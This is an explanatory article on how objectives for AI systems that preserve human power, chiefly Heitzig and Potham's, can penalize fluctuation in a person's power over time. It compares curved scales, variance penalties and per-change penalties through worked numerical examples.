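# Penalizing fluctuation in individuals' power over time

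## What does it mean for a person's power to fluctuate?

In one line of research on artificial intelligence (AI), a person's power is their ability at a given moment to attain many different possible goals. Several groups of researchers have proposed that AI systems should protect or increase the power of the people they affect. They express this as an objective, a quantity that the system tries to make large.

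Fluctuation here means variation in a person's power from one moment to another along a single course of events, whether or not anyone foresaw it. For example, money arrives and runs out, an illness comes and passes, or a road closes for the winter. An objective that covers more than one moment must combine the moments into one number. Any way of doing so determines how much steady power counts relative to power that varies around the same average, even if the designers never considered the question.

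### Why preserve power instead of guessing goals

A common way to build a helpful AI system is to have it infer what a person wants and then pursue that. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., 2024) describes this as difficult because people act against their stated goals, do not always know their goals, and change their minds. A system that optimizes a slightly wrong guess can do serious damage. The paper proposes a system that helps without guessing, by giving the person's actions more influence over what happens next.

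The usual measure of such influence is "empowerment", which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. It captures how much information a person's actions carry about the states that follow. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with two agents in separate locked rooms, one of whom has a key. The agent with the key has more empowerment, even if it never leaves the room.

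The approach works in at least one practical setting. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) trained a coding assistant on programs that people had written, with no feedback about which suggestions users liked. A language model estimated how predictable each stretch of code was, and the assistant learned to write the predictable stretch and stop where the programmer would face a real choice. In a study with 18 participants, people preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time. This small study supports the method as a way to build a coding tool, but it doesn't show that power is the right objective for AI systems in general. Yang and colleagues also found that when an assistant increased one user's empowerment in simulated grid worlds, a bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated environments, depending on the conditions.

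Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and the independent researcher Ram Potham have developed the most detailed objective that covers many people and long stretches of time. They gave a first version in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and revised it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). Their AI system has a model of how the world works and how people would behave if they had various goals, but no beliefs about what anyone actually wants. It uses the model to compute each person's power, combines everyone's power at one moment into a total that gives the weakest the most weight, and then combines these totals over time and over uncertain futures. It favours actions that lead to higher values but doesn't always take the top-scoring one, because the measure may contain errors. In a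 small simulation from 2025, a robot with this objective fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of a person's way in all five training runs, without information about where the person wanted to go. Most of the other support for the proposal is mathematical analysis of simple cases.

### From goals to bits

Heitzig and Potham define individual power starting from the goals a person might have. A goal is a set of states of the world. For example, the goal "being in Lisbon" is the set of all states in which the person is in Lisbon. The list of possible goals must be wide enough that every state fulfils at least one.

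Each possible goal has a capability between 0 and 1, which is the person's discounted probability of attaining it. If the present state fulfils the goal, the capability is 1. Otherwise, it is the average capability over the possible next states, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a goal that a person will reach in exactly three steps with probability 0.8 has a capability of 0.8 × 0.99³, or about 0.78. The probability depends on what the person would actually do when pursuing that goal, including any mistakes.

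The next step raises each capability C to a power ζ (zeta), adds up the results over all possible goals, and takes the logarithm to base 2:

I = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + … + Cₙ^ζ)

Here I is the person's individual power. The exponent ζ must be greater than 1 so that reliable goals count for more than doubtful ones. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses, each leading to one of two further outcomes. The first person has two goals at capability 1, so the sum is 2 for any ζ. The second has four goals at capability ½. With ζ = 1, the second person's sum would also be 2, and the two people would count as equally powerful. With ζ = 2, the second person's sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, half the first person's.

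Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, partly for symmetry. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, each of them a goal. Someone who can bring about any of the four for sure has a power of +2 bits. If one fixed outcome will happen whatever the person does, their power is 0. If pure chance picks among the four, their power with ζ = 2 is −2 bits, as far below zero as full control is above it. Negative power means that chance controls the outcome and the person does not.

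The logarithm turns a count of goals into bits, so each extra bit means twice as many goals. Leaving delay aside, a person who can attain any one of 2 goals for sure has 1 bit of power, a person with 4 such goals has 2 bits, and a person with 8 has 3 bits. In the 2025 version of the proposal, Heitzig and Potham called the choice of a logarithm "somewhat arbitrary", since a later step of their calculation transforms the number again. In the 2026 version, they derived it from the requirement that a person's power add up across independent situations. For example, if a person has 4 sure options in one area of life and 2 in another, and the areas do not affect each other, the person has 8 combinations and therefore 3 bits of power, which is the sum of 2 bits from the first area and 1 bit from the second.

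Counting sure options is a simplified measure of power that works for people who never err, but for others, a longer menu can reduce power. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, people pick the intended item more often than any other but make more mistakes as the menu grows. A moderately accurate chooser (a precision of 3 in their model, with ζ = 2) has about 2.4 bits of power with 19 options but only about 1.5 with 100. It is therefore safer to think of power as an effective number of goals than as the number of options.

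### Steady power and alternating power

Suppose one person has 2 bits of power at every moment, while another alternates between 1 bit and 3 bits from one moment to the next. Who is better placed?

Both average 2 bits, so it is tempting to say that they have the same power on average and differ only in how steady it is. Counted in sure options, however, the steady person always has 4, while the alternating person switches between 2 and 8 and averages 5. On that scale the alternating person has more on average, and a preference for the steady person would mean giving something up for steadiness. One can also build a case that comes out the other way, with a person who alternates between 2 options and 6:

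| Path | Options | Bits | Average options | Average bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Alternating between 1 and 3 bits | 2, 8 | 1, 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Alternating between 2 and 6 options | 2, 6 | 1, 2.58 | 4 | 1.79 |

The phrase "the same average" has no meaning until someone chooses a scale, and choosing bits already settles part of the question about steadiness. An objective that averages bits treats a fall from 4 options to 2 as exactly as bad as a rise from 4 to 8 is good. If a person gains 4 options for half of the time and loses 2 for the other half, the objective scores this the same as having 4 options throughout. Averaging bits therefore disfavors fluctuation in the number of options, even without an added penalty.

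Several existing objectives work like this. Myers and colleagues have their assistant maximize a discounted sum of empowerment over time, and Yang and colleagues use the same kind of sum. Apart from the effect of discounting, which favours earlier moments, swings around the same average in bits don't change these sums. Because empowerment is also logarithmic, swings around the same average number of options do change them. In a related observation about inequality between people, Heitzig and Potham noted in 2025 that an aversion that depends on absolute differences in bits is equivalent to one that depends on ratios between numbers of options.

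One argument for bits as the natural scale over time is that when the choices at two moments are independent, the numbers of options multiply, so adding bits amounts to counting possible sequences of choices. By that count the steady person and the alternating person are equal, since 4 × 4 and 2 × 8 both give 16 sequences. The argument is weaker for Heitzig and Potham's measure, because power at one moment already includes goals that the person can only attain later, so adding up the moments counts some goals more than once. Their additivity requirement doesn't solve this problem, since it covers separate areas of life at the same time, not one life at different times. Bits are a reasonable scale for asking whether steadiness deserves extra weight, but that weight would be on top of what the logarithm already gives it.

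### Four features of a fluctuating path

"Fluctuation" can mean several things, and one can occur without the others. Psychologists who study moods have had to distinguish them because they record people's feelings many times a day and need to describe how those feelings change. *Measuring affect dynamics* (Pirla, Taquet and Quoidbach, 2022) sets out the common measures, and most of the formulas can be applied to power without change.

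The spread of levels is how far a person's power varies from its average, usually measured by the standard deviation. It doesn't depend on the order of the levels, so a person with 1 bit for four moments and then 3 bits for four moments has the same spread as the alternating person.

The size of jumps is how much power changes between neighbouring moments. One measure Pirla and colleagues give is the root mean square of successive differences, which is the square root of the average squared change. It depends heavily on the order of the values. The alternating person's power jumps by 2 bits at every step, while the person with one long low stretch and one long high stretch has a single jump.

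Persistence is the degree to which high or low levels last. The standard measure is the correlation between each level and the one before it, which is close to +1 when high and low periods last long and close to −1 when high and low levels alternate. *Emotional Inertia is Associated with Lower Well-Being* points out that spread and persistence are distinct but mathematically related, and that some measures of jumps mix the two. For a given spread, a more persistent path has smaller jumps.

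| Path in bits | Spread | Typical jump | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3 | 1 | 2 | −0.88 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1 | 0.76 | +0.63 |
| A coin toss between 1 and 3 at every moment (long-run values) | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

All three paths have the same spread and, in the long run, the same average. An objective that responds only to spread therefore treats them the same, though a person might well care which one they live through. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 penalty is of this kind. They describe the effect of its main parameter as independent of the order of moments, and only the separate discounting of later moments makes the order matter.

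Unlike the other three, predictability can't be read off a record of the path, because it depends on what someone could have known beforehand. Eight coin tosses have a 1 in 256 chance of producing the sequence 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, while a fixed calendar produces it every time. Ecologists make the same distinction when they study environments. Bernhardt, O'Connor and colleagues (2020), in *Life in fluctuating environments*, note that daily and seasonal cycles vary a lot but are still predictable. They describe persistence as one source of predictability, since today's conditions are then a good guide to tomorrow's. A regular cycle is another source, and it doesn't require persistence. The alternating person's path has none, yet it is perfectly predictable when the calendar is fixed. Warning signs are a third source. An organism can foresee an irregular drop in oxygen if a rise in temperature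 usually comes shortly before it, and a worker may likewise see a layoff coming from the firm's empty order book.

Researchers often conflate these features. *Hidden dynamics of economic hardship*, a study of young children in poverty, cites a review that counted 15 different measures of unpredictability in 21 recent studies. One measure in this literature, the standard deviation of income, captures spread, so it gives the same figure for a seasonal worker who knows when their income will rise and fall as for a worker who never knows what they will earn next month.

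Under Heitzig and Potham's definition, a rise in power that is certain to happen must also be gradual. If new options are certain to open up at the next moment, whatever the person does now, the goals behind those options already count today, reduced only by the discount. Power today can therefore be at most ζ × log₂(1/γ) bits below power at the next moment, where γ (gamma) is the discount factor. With ζ = 2 and γ = 0.99 this is about 0.03 bits, so a certain rise from 1 bit to 3 takes at least 69 steps. Falls can be sudden, because a goal can become unreachable from one moment to the next. If one step is a day, the alternating person's low moments have to come about ten weeks before the high ones, so the example fits seasons of a year better than hours of a day. Short dips that are certain to end barely lower power on this measure, because the person loses very little by waiting.

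### Fluctuation without risk, and risk without fluctuation

If a person's power alternates on a schedule that everyone knows in advance, the fluctuation involves no risk, because only one course of events is possible. Someone may still dislike it for reasons other than uncertainty, for instance because the person can do too little when their power is low.

Risk can also occur without any fluctuation. Suppose a single coin toss at the start of a person's life gives them 3 bits of power at every later moment if it lands heads, and 1 bit if it lands tails. Before the toss, their expected power is 2 bits, the same as the steady person's, but they face a serious gamble. After the toss, their power never changes, whichever way the coin lands. A fresh toss at every moment would produce both risk and fluctuation, as do most of the ups and downs of ordinary life, such as illness or irregular work.

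## How can a penalty on fluctuation be written into an objective?

An objective can favour steady power in three main ways. One is to apply a curved scale to the power at each moment before adding up the results, as Heitzig and Potham do. Machine-learning researchers more often take the average power and subtract a multiple of its variance. Economists have also studied objectives that penalize every change between neighbouring moments.

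These methods' scores are easier to compare when converted to steady equivalents. A path's steady equivalent is the constant level of power that an objective ranks equal to it. For example, a path that alternates between 1 and 3 bits has an average of 2 bits. If an objective ranks it equal to a constant 1.7 bits, the penalty for fluctuation is 0.3 bits.

### A curved scale for each moment

On a concave scale, each further bit of power adds less than the one before. If an objective converts the power at each moment to such a scale and adds up the results, losing a bit at one moment weighs more than gaining a bit at another. In Heitzig and Potham's 2026 version, the score for one course of events is

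T = −log₂ (2^(−ηP₀) + γ·2^(−ηP₁) + γ²·2^(−ηP₂) + …)

Here P₀ is total power now, P₁ is total power at the next moment, and so on. A later moment u has weight γ^(u−t), where t is the present and γ is the AI system's discount factor, which is separate from the one in the power measure. The parameter η (eta) is the intertemporal inequality aversion. The parameter ρ (rho) governs how the objective combines the scores of different possible courses of events, and a later section covers it. The examples below involve one person and set the parameter for inequality between people to 1, so P is this person's power in bits.

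The term 2^(−ηP) measures the lack of power at a moment. With η = 1, it equals one divided by the number of options, so 2 options give ½ and 8 options give ⅛. The formula adds up this term over time, and the minus sign means that a smaller sum gives a higher score. Each additional moment increases the sum, so T falls as a path gets longer. For example, with η = 1 and no discounting, having 2 bits of power for one moment gives T = 2, while having 2 bits for four moments gives T = 0. Scores are therefore only comparable between paths of the same length.

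To find the steady equivalent without discounting, one averages the terms, takes minus the logarithm and divides by η. For the path between 1 and 3 bits with η = 1, the average of ½ and ⅛ is 5/16, and −log₂(5/16) is about 1.68 bits. Other values of η give the following results:

| η | Steady equivalent in bits | Loss in bits | Steady equivalent in options |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
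| 0.1 | 1.97 | 0.03 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 1.68 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 0.54 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 2.1 |
| very large | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When η is close to 0, the objective averages bits, and the logarithm already penalizes fluctuation. A larger η adds to that penalty. As η grows, the term for the worst moment outweighs all the others, and the steady equivalent approaches the level at that moment.

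Without discounting, it takes 2^η moments at one bit above a given level to make up for one moment at one bit below it. That is 1.07 moments for η = 0.1, two for η = 1 and four for η = 2. With η = 1, the path 1, 3, 3 therefore ranks equal to 2, 2, 2. If there is only one other moment, however, no amount of power at that moment can make up for the missing bit. The objective ranks 2, 2 above 1, 20, although 20 bits is about a million options. So η = 1 is already a strong preference for steadiness, even though it may look like a neutral default.

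### How much a swing costs

For small swings, a short formula gives the loss. Let m be the average level, v the variance and d the deviation from the average at a given moment. Write a for η × ln 2, so that 2^(−ηP) = e^(−aP). When deviations are small, e^(−ad) is about 1 − ad + a²d²/2. The deviations average to zero, so the average of e^(−aP) is about e^(−am) × (1 + a²v/2). Taking the logarithm and dividing by −a gives

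steady equivalent ≈ m − a·v/2 ≈ m − 0.35·η·v

because half of ln 2 is about 0.35. The loss in bits is therefore about 0.35 times η times the variance. The path between 1 and 3 bits has a variance of 1, so the formula predicts a loss of 0.035 bits at η = 0.1, which is almost exact. At η = 1 it predicts 0.35 and the true loss is 0.32, and at η = 2 it predicts 0.69 and the true loss is 0.54. Doubling a small swing roughly quadruples its cost.

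The exact loss depends on how far power swings in bits, but not on the level it swings around. At η = 1, a path between 11 and 13 bits loses 0.32 bits, the same as a path between 1 and 3. This may not be right, since someone who moves between 2,048 and 8,192 options may hardly notice the difference, while someone who moves between 2 and 8 surely does.

The approximation also leaves out a useful feature of the curved scale, which penalizes a rare deep dip more than a rare high peak even when the average and variance are the same. For example, the paths 0, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 both have an average of 2 bits and a variance of 1. With η = 1, the path with the dip has a steady equivalent of 1.55 bits, and the path with the peak has a steady equivalent of 1.76 bits. An objective meant to guard against disempowerment should make this distinction, which is impossible using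 variance alone.

### The axioms behind the formula

Heitzig and Potham derive their formula from eight axioms, which they label T1 to T8:

- T1: The score depends only on total power at each moment.
- T2: The score varies continuously with power, and more power at any moment always raises it.
- T3 (independence): If two paths have the same power at some moment, the level they share there doesn't affect which path ranks higher.
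- T4 (disempowerment focus): An extra final moment at which everyone has unlimited power leaves the score unchanged.
- T5 (prefix independence): Putting the same earlier moment in front of two paths doesn't change which ranks higher.
- T6 (impatience): If two paths differ only in the order of their first two levels, the one with the higher level first ranks higher.
- T7 (delay invariance): Multiplying every capability by the same discount, as if every goal took equally longer to attain, doesn't change any ranking.
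- T8 (additivity): If a single person faces a one-off situation made up of two unrelated parts, the scores of the parts add up.

The first three axioms and a theorem Gérard Debreu published in 1959 imply that the score must be a sum with one term per moment, or a transformation of such a sum. T5 makes the weights shrink or grow by a constant factor from each moment to the next, and T6 makes them shrink.

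T7 restricts the shape of the scale. Because power is logarithmic, a common discount on all capabilities subtracts the same number of bits from every moment. Most concave scales fail T7 because this subtraction can change how they rank two paths. Suppose that an objective added up the square roots of bits. The path 1, 4 would then tie with a steady 2.25, since 1 + 2 = 2 × 1.5. With one bit less at every moment, a steady 1.25 would score higher than the path 0, 3, by 2.24 to 1.73. Only straight lines and exponential curves satisfy T7, so the penalty for a swing doesn't depend on the level of power. T8 then fixes the outer logarithm.

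T8 covers only one-off situations because additivity over several moments would conflict with a preference for steadiness. Suppose a person's power alternates 1, 3 bits in one area of life and 3, 1 bits in another. The swings cancel out, so the combined path is a steady 4 bits. With η = 1, however, the two areas taken separately have steady equivalents of 1.68 bits each, which add up to only 3.36 bits because scoring each area separately ignores the cancellation.

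Proposition 5 of the 2026 paper leaves three families of formulas. The first is a plain discounted sum of bits, which is unaffected by swings around the same average. The second has a negative η and rewards swings. With η = −1 it averages options instead of bits, so the path between 1 and 3 bits is equivalent to a steady log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits. The third is the formula above with η > 0. Heitzig and Potham choose it because they want the AI system to reduce inequality of power over time. They give little argument for this aim. In the 2025 version, they wrote that they found it natural to discourage the system from trading current power against later power too much.

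Together with the other axioms, however, the fourth axiom, T4, already implies a penalty on fluctuation. T4 requires the term for an extra moment of unlimited power to shrink to zero, which happens only when η > 0. In a plain sum of bits, or with a negative η, that moment would raise the score without limit, so anyone who wants a plain average must reject T4. The axiom expresses a substantive view that what matters is how much power people lack, and that great power at one moment counts for little.

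The 2025 version used the same scale for each moment but required η to be greater than 1. The requirements differ because in 2025 Heitzig and Potham measured concavity relative to a quantity they had already curved to express aversion to inequality between people, whereas in 2026 they measured it relative to bits. With η set to 1.1, as in their 2025 simulation, the path between 1 and 3 bits is worth about 1.65 bits.

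### Why the order of moments drops out

Without discounting, the formula gives the sequences 1, 3, 1, 3 and 1, 1, 3, 3 the same score, because both sums contain the same four terms. A different concave scale would not change this, since the cause is the independence axiom, T3.

Suppose that someone dislikes changes and therefore ranks 1, 1, 3, 3 above 1, 3, 1, 3. These paths have the same first and last levels, and under T3, replacing those shared levels doesn't change the ranking. With 3 at the start and 1 at the end, the paths become 3, 1, 3, 1 and 3, 3, 1, 1, so T3 requires that 3, 1, 3, 1 rank higher. But someone who dislikes changes would surely prefer 3, 3, 1, 1, and T3 doesn't allow both preferences.

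In *Expectation and Variation in Multi-Period Decisions* (1989), the economist Itzhak Gilboa uses this kind of example to argue against the standard way of adding up periods. He explains that no weighted sum can represent a preference for fewer changes, even if each period has its own scale. The example has the same mathematical structure as the Ellsberg paradox, a pattern of choices under uncertainty that conflicts with a similar axiom. Gilboa also argues that this kind of axiom is less convincing when it concerns time. Under uncertainty, only one possible state of the world comes about, so what would have happened in the others can seem irrelevant, whereas the same person lives through all the moments of a life in order.

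Discounting makes order matter because earlier moments weigh more, so T6 favours whichever path has more power sooner. It ranks 1, 3, 1, 3 slightly above 1, 1, 3, 3, even though the second path changes less often. With η = 1 and γ = 0.99, the sums inside the logarithm are 1.235 and 1.239 respectively, and the smaller sum is better. The effect is small, but here it works against steadiness from one moment to the next.

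### Subtracting the variance

The second method subtracts λ (lambda) times the variance from the average level. It is easy to explain and has only one parameter. For small swings it agrees with the curved scale if λ is about 0.35 times η. For larger swings it has a serious flaw, because it penalizes upward and downward deviations alike.

Suppose λ = 2. The steady path 2, 2 has an average of 2 and no variance, so it scores 2. The path 2, 4 has an average of 3 and a variance of 1, so it scores 3 − 2 = 1. The first path scores higher, although power on the second is never lower and is higher at one moment. Similarly, the path that alternates between 1 and 3 bits scores 0, while a constant 1 bit scores 1.

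With a smaller λ, the problem remains but starts at a larger gain. If one of two equal moments rises by g bits, the average rises by g/2 and the variance by g²/4, so the score falls whenever g is greater than 2/λ. On a long path, the threshold for a rise at a single moment is close to 1/λ, so with λ = 2, a gain of more than about half a bit lowers the score. T2 excludes any objective of this kind.

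This method also gives the past too much influence. With λ = 2, the objective ranks having 2 bits today above having 4 for a person who had 2 yesterday, but ranks 4 above 2 for a person who had 4 yesterday. T5 excludes this reversal.

Some economists accept such rankings as a description of how people feel. *Modeling nonmonotone preferences* (Wakai, 2011) builds a model in which a person dislikes volatility so strongly that they reject what looks like an improvement, and uses it to capture an extreme dislike of losses. The model may describe some choices about saving and spending well, but it would give an AI system meant to protect people's power a reason to withhold power from them.

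### Penalties on reward volatility

Variance penalties have long been used in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. Most of them penalize the variance of the total reward, which measures risk. This variance is hard to compute step by step, so earlier methods often train an additional component to estimate it. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces that component with statistical estimates that require less computation. In a case study on superconductor manufacturing, the method achieved a 74% reduction in the variability of the current that the material can carry. A penalty on the variance of the total would not discourage a swing that repeats on a fixed schedule, because the total would be the same every time.

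Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, instead penalize the variance of the rewards at individual steps, which they call reward volatility. Their motivating example is a bank, which monitors profits and losses daily and cannot wait for the year-end total. In their illustration, a system can repeat either of two actions, and every outcome is certain. Both actions bring the same total reward, but one has 100 times the volatility of the other. The variance of the total is zero for both, so penalizing it doesn't distinguish between them, while penalizing volatility favours the smoother action. Low volatility also keeps the variance of the total low, up to a factor that depends on discounting. But low variance of the total doesn't guarantee low volatility, since a share price can move a lot during the day and still end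 where it began.

This penalty comes close to a penalty on fluctuation in power, with reward in the place of power. It doesn't depend on the order of steps. It also combines foreseen unevenness over time with uncertainty, as Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026), in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*, show with a simple case. A system receives two rewards that always add up to 1. It chooses a number a, which is both the expected size of the first reward and its standard deviation. The volatility, added up over the two steps, is

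2a² + 2(a − ½)²

The first term measures uncertainty and is zero when a = 0, while the second measures unevenness and is zero when a = ½. Their sum is smallest at a = ¼, so minimizing it makes the split more even but adds some uncertainty.

In a simulated trading problem, this mixture had an unwanted effect. The system had to sell a million shares within five days. Selling quickly lowers the price, while selling slowly leaves the trader exposed to market movements. A very cautious trader should sell everything at once, but under the penalty on reward volatility the system never did, however strong the penalty, because an immediate sale concentrates the losses in the first step and makes the rewards uneven.

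Cacciamani and colleagues therefore measure each reward against its own expected value. A schedule that is certain in advance then incurs no penalty, and a system with a strong enough penalty sells at once. This suits a measure of risk but not a penalty on fluctuation, because it removes the predictable changes that such a penalty needs to count. If a person's power rose and fell on a fixed calendar, there would be no penalty.

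In one of their experiments, set in a small grid world, a system received 35 points for reaching a goal and lost a point for each step that didn't reach it. With a medium variance penalty, the system took the same risky corridor as one without a penalty but made a couple of waiting moves before entering the goal, losing points to get the same reward later. Cacciamani and colleagues suggest that this is probably because random errors delay some runs, so aiming for a large reward at an early step would increase the measured variability.

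A known correction stops pure gains from counting as losses by leaving out part of a gain whenever this improves the score. Cacciamani and colleagues apply it to uncertain rewards, but the arithmetic also works for levels along a path. For the path 2, 4 with λ = 2, the best choice is to count the second level as 2.5, which gives an average of 2.25, a variance of 0.0625 and a score of 2.125. This is higher than the score for the path 2, 2. But 2, 10 would also score 2.125, since everything above 2.5 is left out. The corrected objective therefore gives a system no reason to prefer the larger gain, whereas the curved scale always gives further gains some value.

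### Charging for each change

To distinguish 1, 3, 1, 3 from 1, 1, 3, 3, an objective must respond to neighbouring moments together. Gilboa does this by replacing the independence axiom with a weaker one. Two paths may have a stretch of time in common, and one may replace the shared levels there without changing the ranking, but only if the paths also agree at the moments just before and just after the stretch. This condition blocks the argument above, because the paths differ right next to the moments that they share. The formula that results, with bits as the measure of value, is

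V = w₁P₁ + … + wₙPₙ − c₂·|P₂ − P₁| − … − cₙ·|Pₙ − Pₙ₋₁|

Each moment has a weight w, and each change has a penalty c per bit. Gilboa calls a person variation averse if, roughly, they value an improvement less when it increases variation than when it leaves variation unchanged. In this model, a person is variation averse exactly when all the penalties are positive.

The penalty must be small enough that a pure gain in power never lowers the score. A rise at one moment can increase the difference from both the moment before and the moment after, so the penalties per bit on those two differences must not add up to more than the moment's weight. With four equally weighted moments, each weight is ¼, so a uniform penalty can be at most ⅛ per bit. At that rate, the path 1, 1, 3, 3 has a total change of 2 bits and scores 2 − 2/8 = 1.75, while 1, 3, 1, 3 has a total change of 6 bits and scores 2 −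 6/8 = 1.25. On longer paths with the highest permitted penalty, the score for constant alternation approaches that of a steady 1 bit, the level at the worst moment, and the score for a single jump halfway through approaches that of a steady 2 bits, the average.

The formula's main drawback is that it penalizes rises as well as falls. A person whose power grows from 1 bit to 3 and stays there incurs the same penalty as one whose power drops from 3 to 1. Spreading the growth over many small steps doesn't reduce the penalty, which depends only on the total distance moved. Squaring each change would penalize many small steps less than one big jump, but a large enough rise at a single moment would then lower the score again, as with the variance.

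*Loss Aversion in a Multi-Period Model* (Shalev, 1996) extends the approach by weighting rises and falls separately, so an objective can penalize only falls. With four equally weighted moments, this penalty can be as high as ¼ per bit without a pure gain ever lowering the score. The table below compares the methods on five paths, without discounting. The curved scale has η = 1, the variance has a weight of 2, and the per-bit penalties are at their upper limits.

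| Path in bits | Curved scale | Variance penalty | Charge for all changes | Charge for falls only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 2, 4 | 2.30 | 1 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 1, 3, 1, 3 | 1.68 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1.68 | 0 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 3, 3, 1, 1 | 1.68 | 0 | 1.75 | 1.5 |

A penalty on falls alone treats power of 1, 1, 3, 3 bits over time as no worse than a steady 2 bits, although the person spends half the time with only 1 bit.

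Shalev's model has no upper limit, so a path can rank lower even though it is better at every moment. Shalev omits the limit because of evidence about how people choose. In experiments on salaries and class rankings by Christopher Hsee and Robert Abelson, for instance, most participants preferred a rising sequence to one that stayed at the final high level throughout, and more chose a constant low level than a sequence that fell to that level. Between 67% and 83% expressed preferences of this kind. These findings describe how people feel about sequences of outcomes. They don't show that a person is better off with fewer options today so that tomorrow's won't feel like a decline, so an objective for an AI system has good reason to keep the limit.

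A penalty on changes also requires memory, because evaluating the present moment depends on how much power people had the moment before. Heitzig and Potham's score for the future doesn't use that information. Wakai (2008), in *A Model of Utility Smoothing*, offers a forward-looking alternative that compares the current level with the average of future levels, treats the difference as a gain or a loss, and discounts gains more than losses. The model is consistent over time, so a plan that is best today is still best when the time comes to carry it out.

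The curved scale can be combined with a penalty on changes, because Gilboa's formula allows any scale for the value of a moment. The curved scale alone is the special case in which all penalties are zero. One could therefore keep the term 2^(−ηP) as the measure of lack of power and add a penalty whenever this lack increases from one moment to the next. With η = 1 and a penalty of half of each increase, 1, 1, 3, 3 keeps its steady equivalent of 1.68 bits, while 1, 3, 1, 3 and 3, 3, 1, 1 fall to 1.48. A pure gain still never lowers the score, and delaying all goals equally still doesn't change any ranking. Such an objective loses T3 and T5, and the system would have to record the previous level of power as part of its description of the world.

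## Whose fluctuation does the objective see, each person's or the total's?

An objective that covers several people can penalize fluctuation in each person's power or in the total. If two people swap levels of power, each person's power changes but the total stays the same. Heitzig and Potham's main formula combines everyone's power at each moment before comparing moments, so its penalty on fluctuation applies to the total.

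### Combining people at one moment

In Heitzig and Potham's 2026 version, total power at one moment is

P = −log₂ (2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … + 2^(−ξIₙ))

Here I₁ to Iₙ are the powers of n people, measured in bits, and ξ (xi) > 0 is the aversion to inequality across people. Each term measures one person's lack of power. With ξ = 1, a person with 1 bit contributes ½, one with 2 bits contributes ¼, and one with 10 bits contributes less than 0.001.

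The weakest people contribute the largest terms, so they have the most influence on P. Suppose one person has 1 bit and another has 2, which makes P about 0.42. Giving the weaker person one more bit raises P to 1, while giving the stronger person eight more bits raises it to slightly less than 1.

The axioms behind this formula resemble those for combining moments. P must not depend on who holds which level of power, and adding a person with unlimited power must leave it unchanged. Heitzig and Potham also require that P rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one without reversing their order. Under another axiom, no gain for one person can make up for certain losses to an equally powerful person. Either of these last two axioms, together with the others, is enough to produce the exponential terms.

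The resulting protection for weak people is strong. With ξ = 1, if one person falls from 1 bit of power to 0, no gain by one other person who started with 1 bit can compensate. With ξ = 2, even unlimited power for three such people is not enough. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this may seem extreme and defend it with the idea of minimal individual rights. The trade-offs are milder among people with many options. In the 2025 version, they calculated that with ξ = 1, two extra options for one person can make up for one option lost by another who had equally many. If the person who gains already has twice as many options as the person who loses one, it takes five extra options.

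Although P is a total, it falls as the number of people grows. If n people each have I bits of power, P is ξI − log₂ n. With ξ = 1, a hundred people with 2 bits each have a P of about −4.6, and if the population doubles, P falls by one bit although nobody has lost any power. The formula assumes a fixed set of people. If designers let births and deaths change the set, population growth would count as a loss of power under the objective.

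### Trading places or moving together

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham motivated their penalty on fluctuation with an example of two people at two moments. In the "swapping" case, one person has 1 bit of power and the other has 2, and then they trade places. In the "together" case, both have 1 bit and then both have 2.

| Case | Person A | Person B | P at each moment (ξ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0.42, 0.42 |
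| Together | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |

In both cases, each person spends one moment at 1 bit and one at 2 bits, so each person's power has the same spread over time and only the total's path differs.

The time formula adds up 2^(−ηP), which equals the sum of everyone's lack of power at a moment, raised to the power η. With swapping, this sum is ½ + ¼ = 0.75 at both moments, so the loss without discounting is 2 × 0.75^η. With together, the sum is 1 at the first moment and 0.5 at the second, so the loss is 1 + 0.5^η. The objective prefers the smaller loss:

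| η | Loss with swapping | Loss with together | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 1.71 | Together |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Tie |
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.25 | Swapping |

Together has a higher average P than swapping, 0.5 against 0.42, because the two people have equal power at every moment, but swapping has the steadier P. A larger η gives more weight to steadiness, and at η = 1 the two cases tie for any ξ and any two levels of power. The loss is then a plain sum over all people and moments, so it doesn't matter how the low levels are distributed across people and moments. Discounting breaks the tie slightly in favor of swapping, because together has its low level first.

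In 2025, Heitzig and Potham required η to be greater than 1 because they wanted the AI system to prefer swapping. The value in their simulation, 1.1, only narrowly ranks swapping higher, with losses of 1.457 and 1.467. The 2026 version also permits values between 0 and 1, which reverse this ranking, so designers who still want swapping to rank higher have to set η above 1.

It isn't obvious that a low in people's power should count as worse when everyone has it at the same time. A person's power in this framework already depends on how other people are likely to behave, so the individual figures already include any help others would give. Adding a penalty for shared lows because nobody is in a position to help anybody else would therefore count the same disadvantage twice. A better reason would have to concern something the individual figures leave out, such as people's ability as a group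 to resist an AI system or repair a failing institution.

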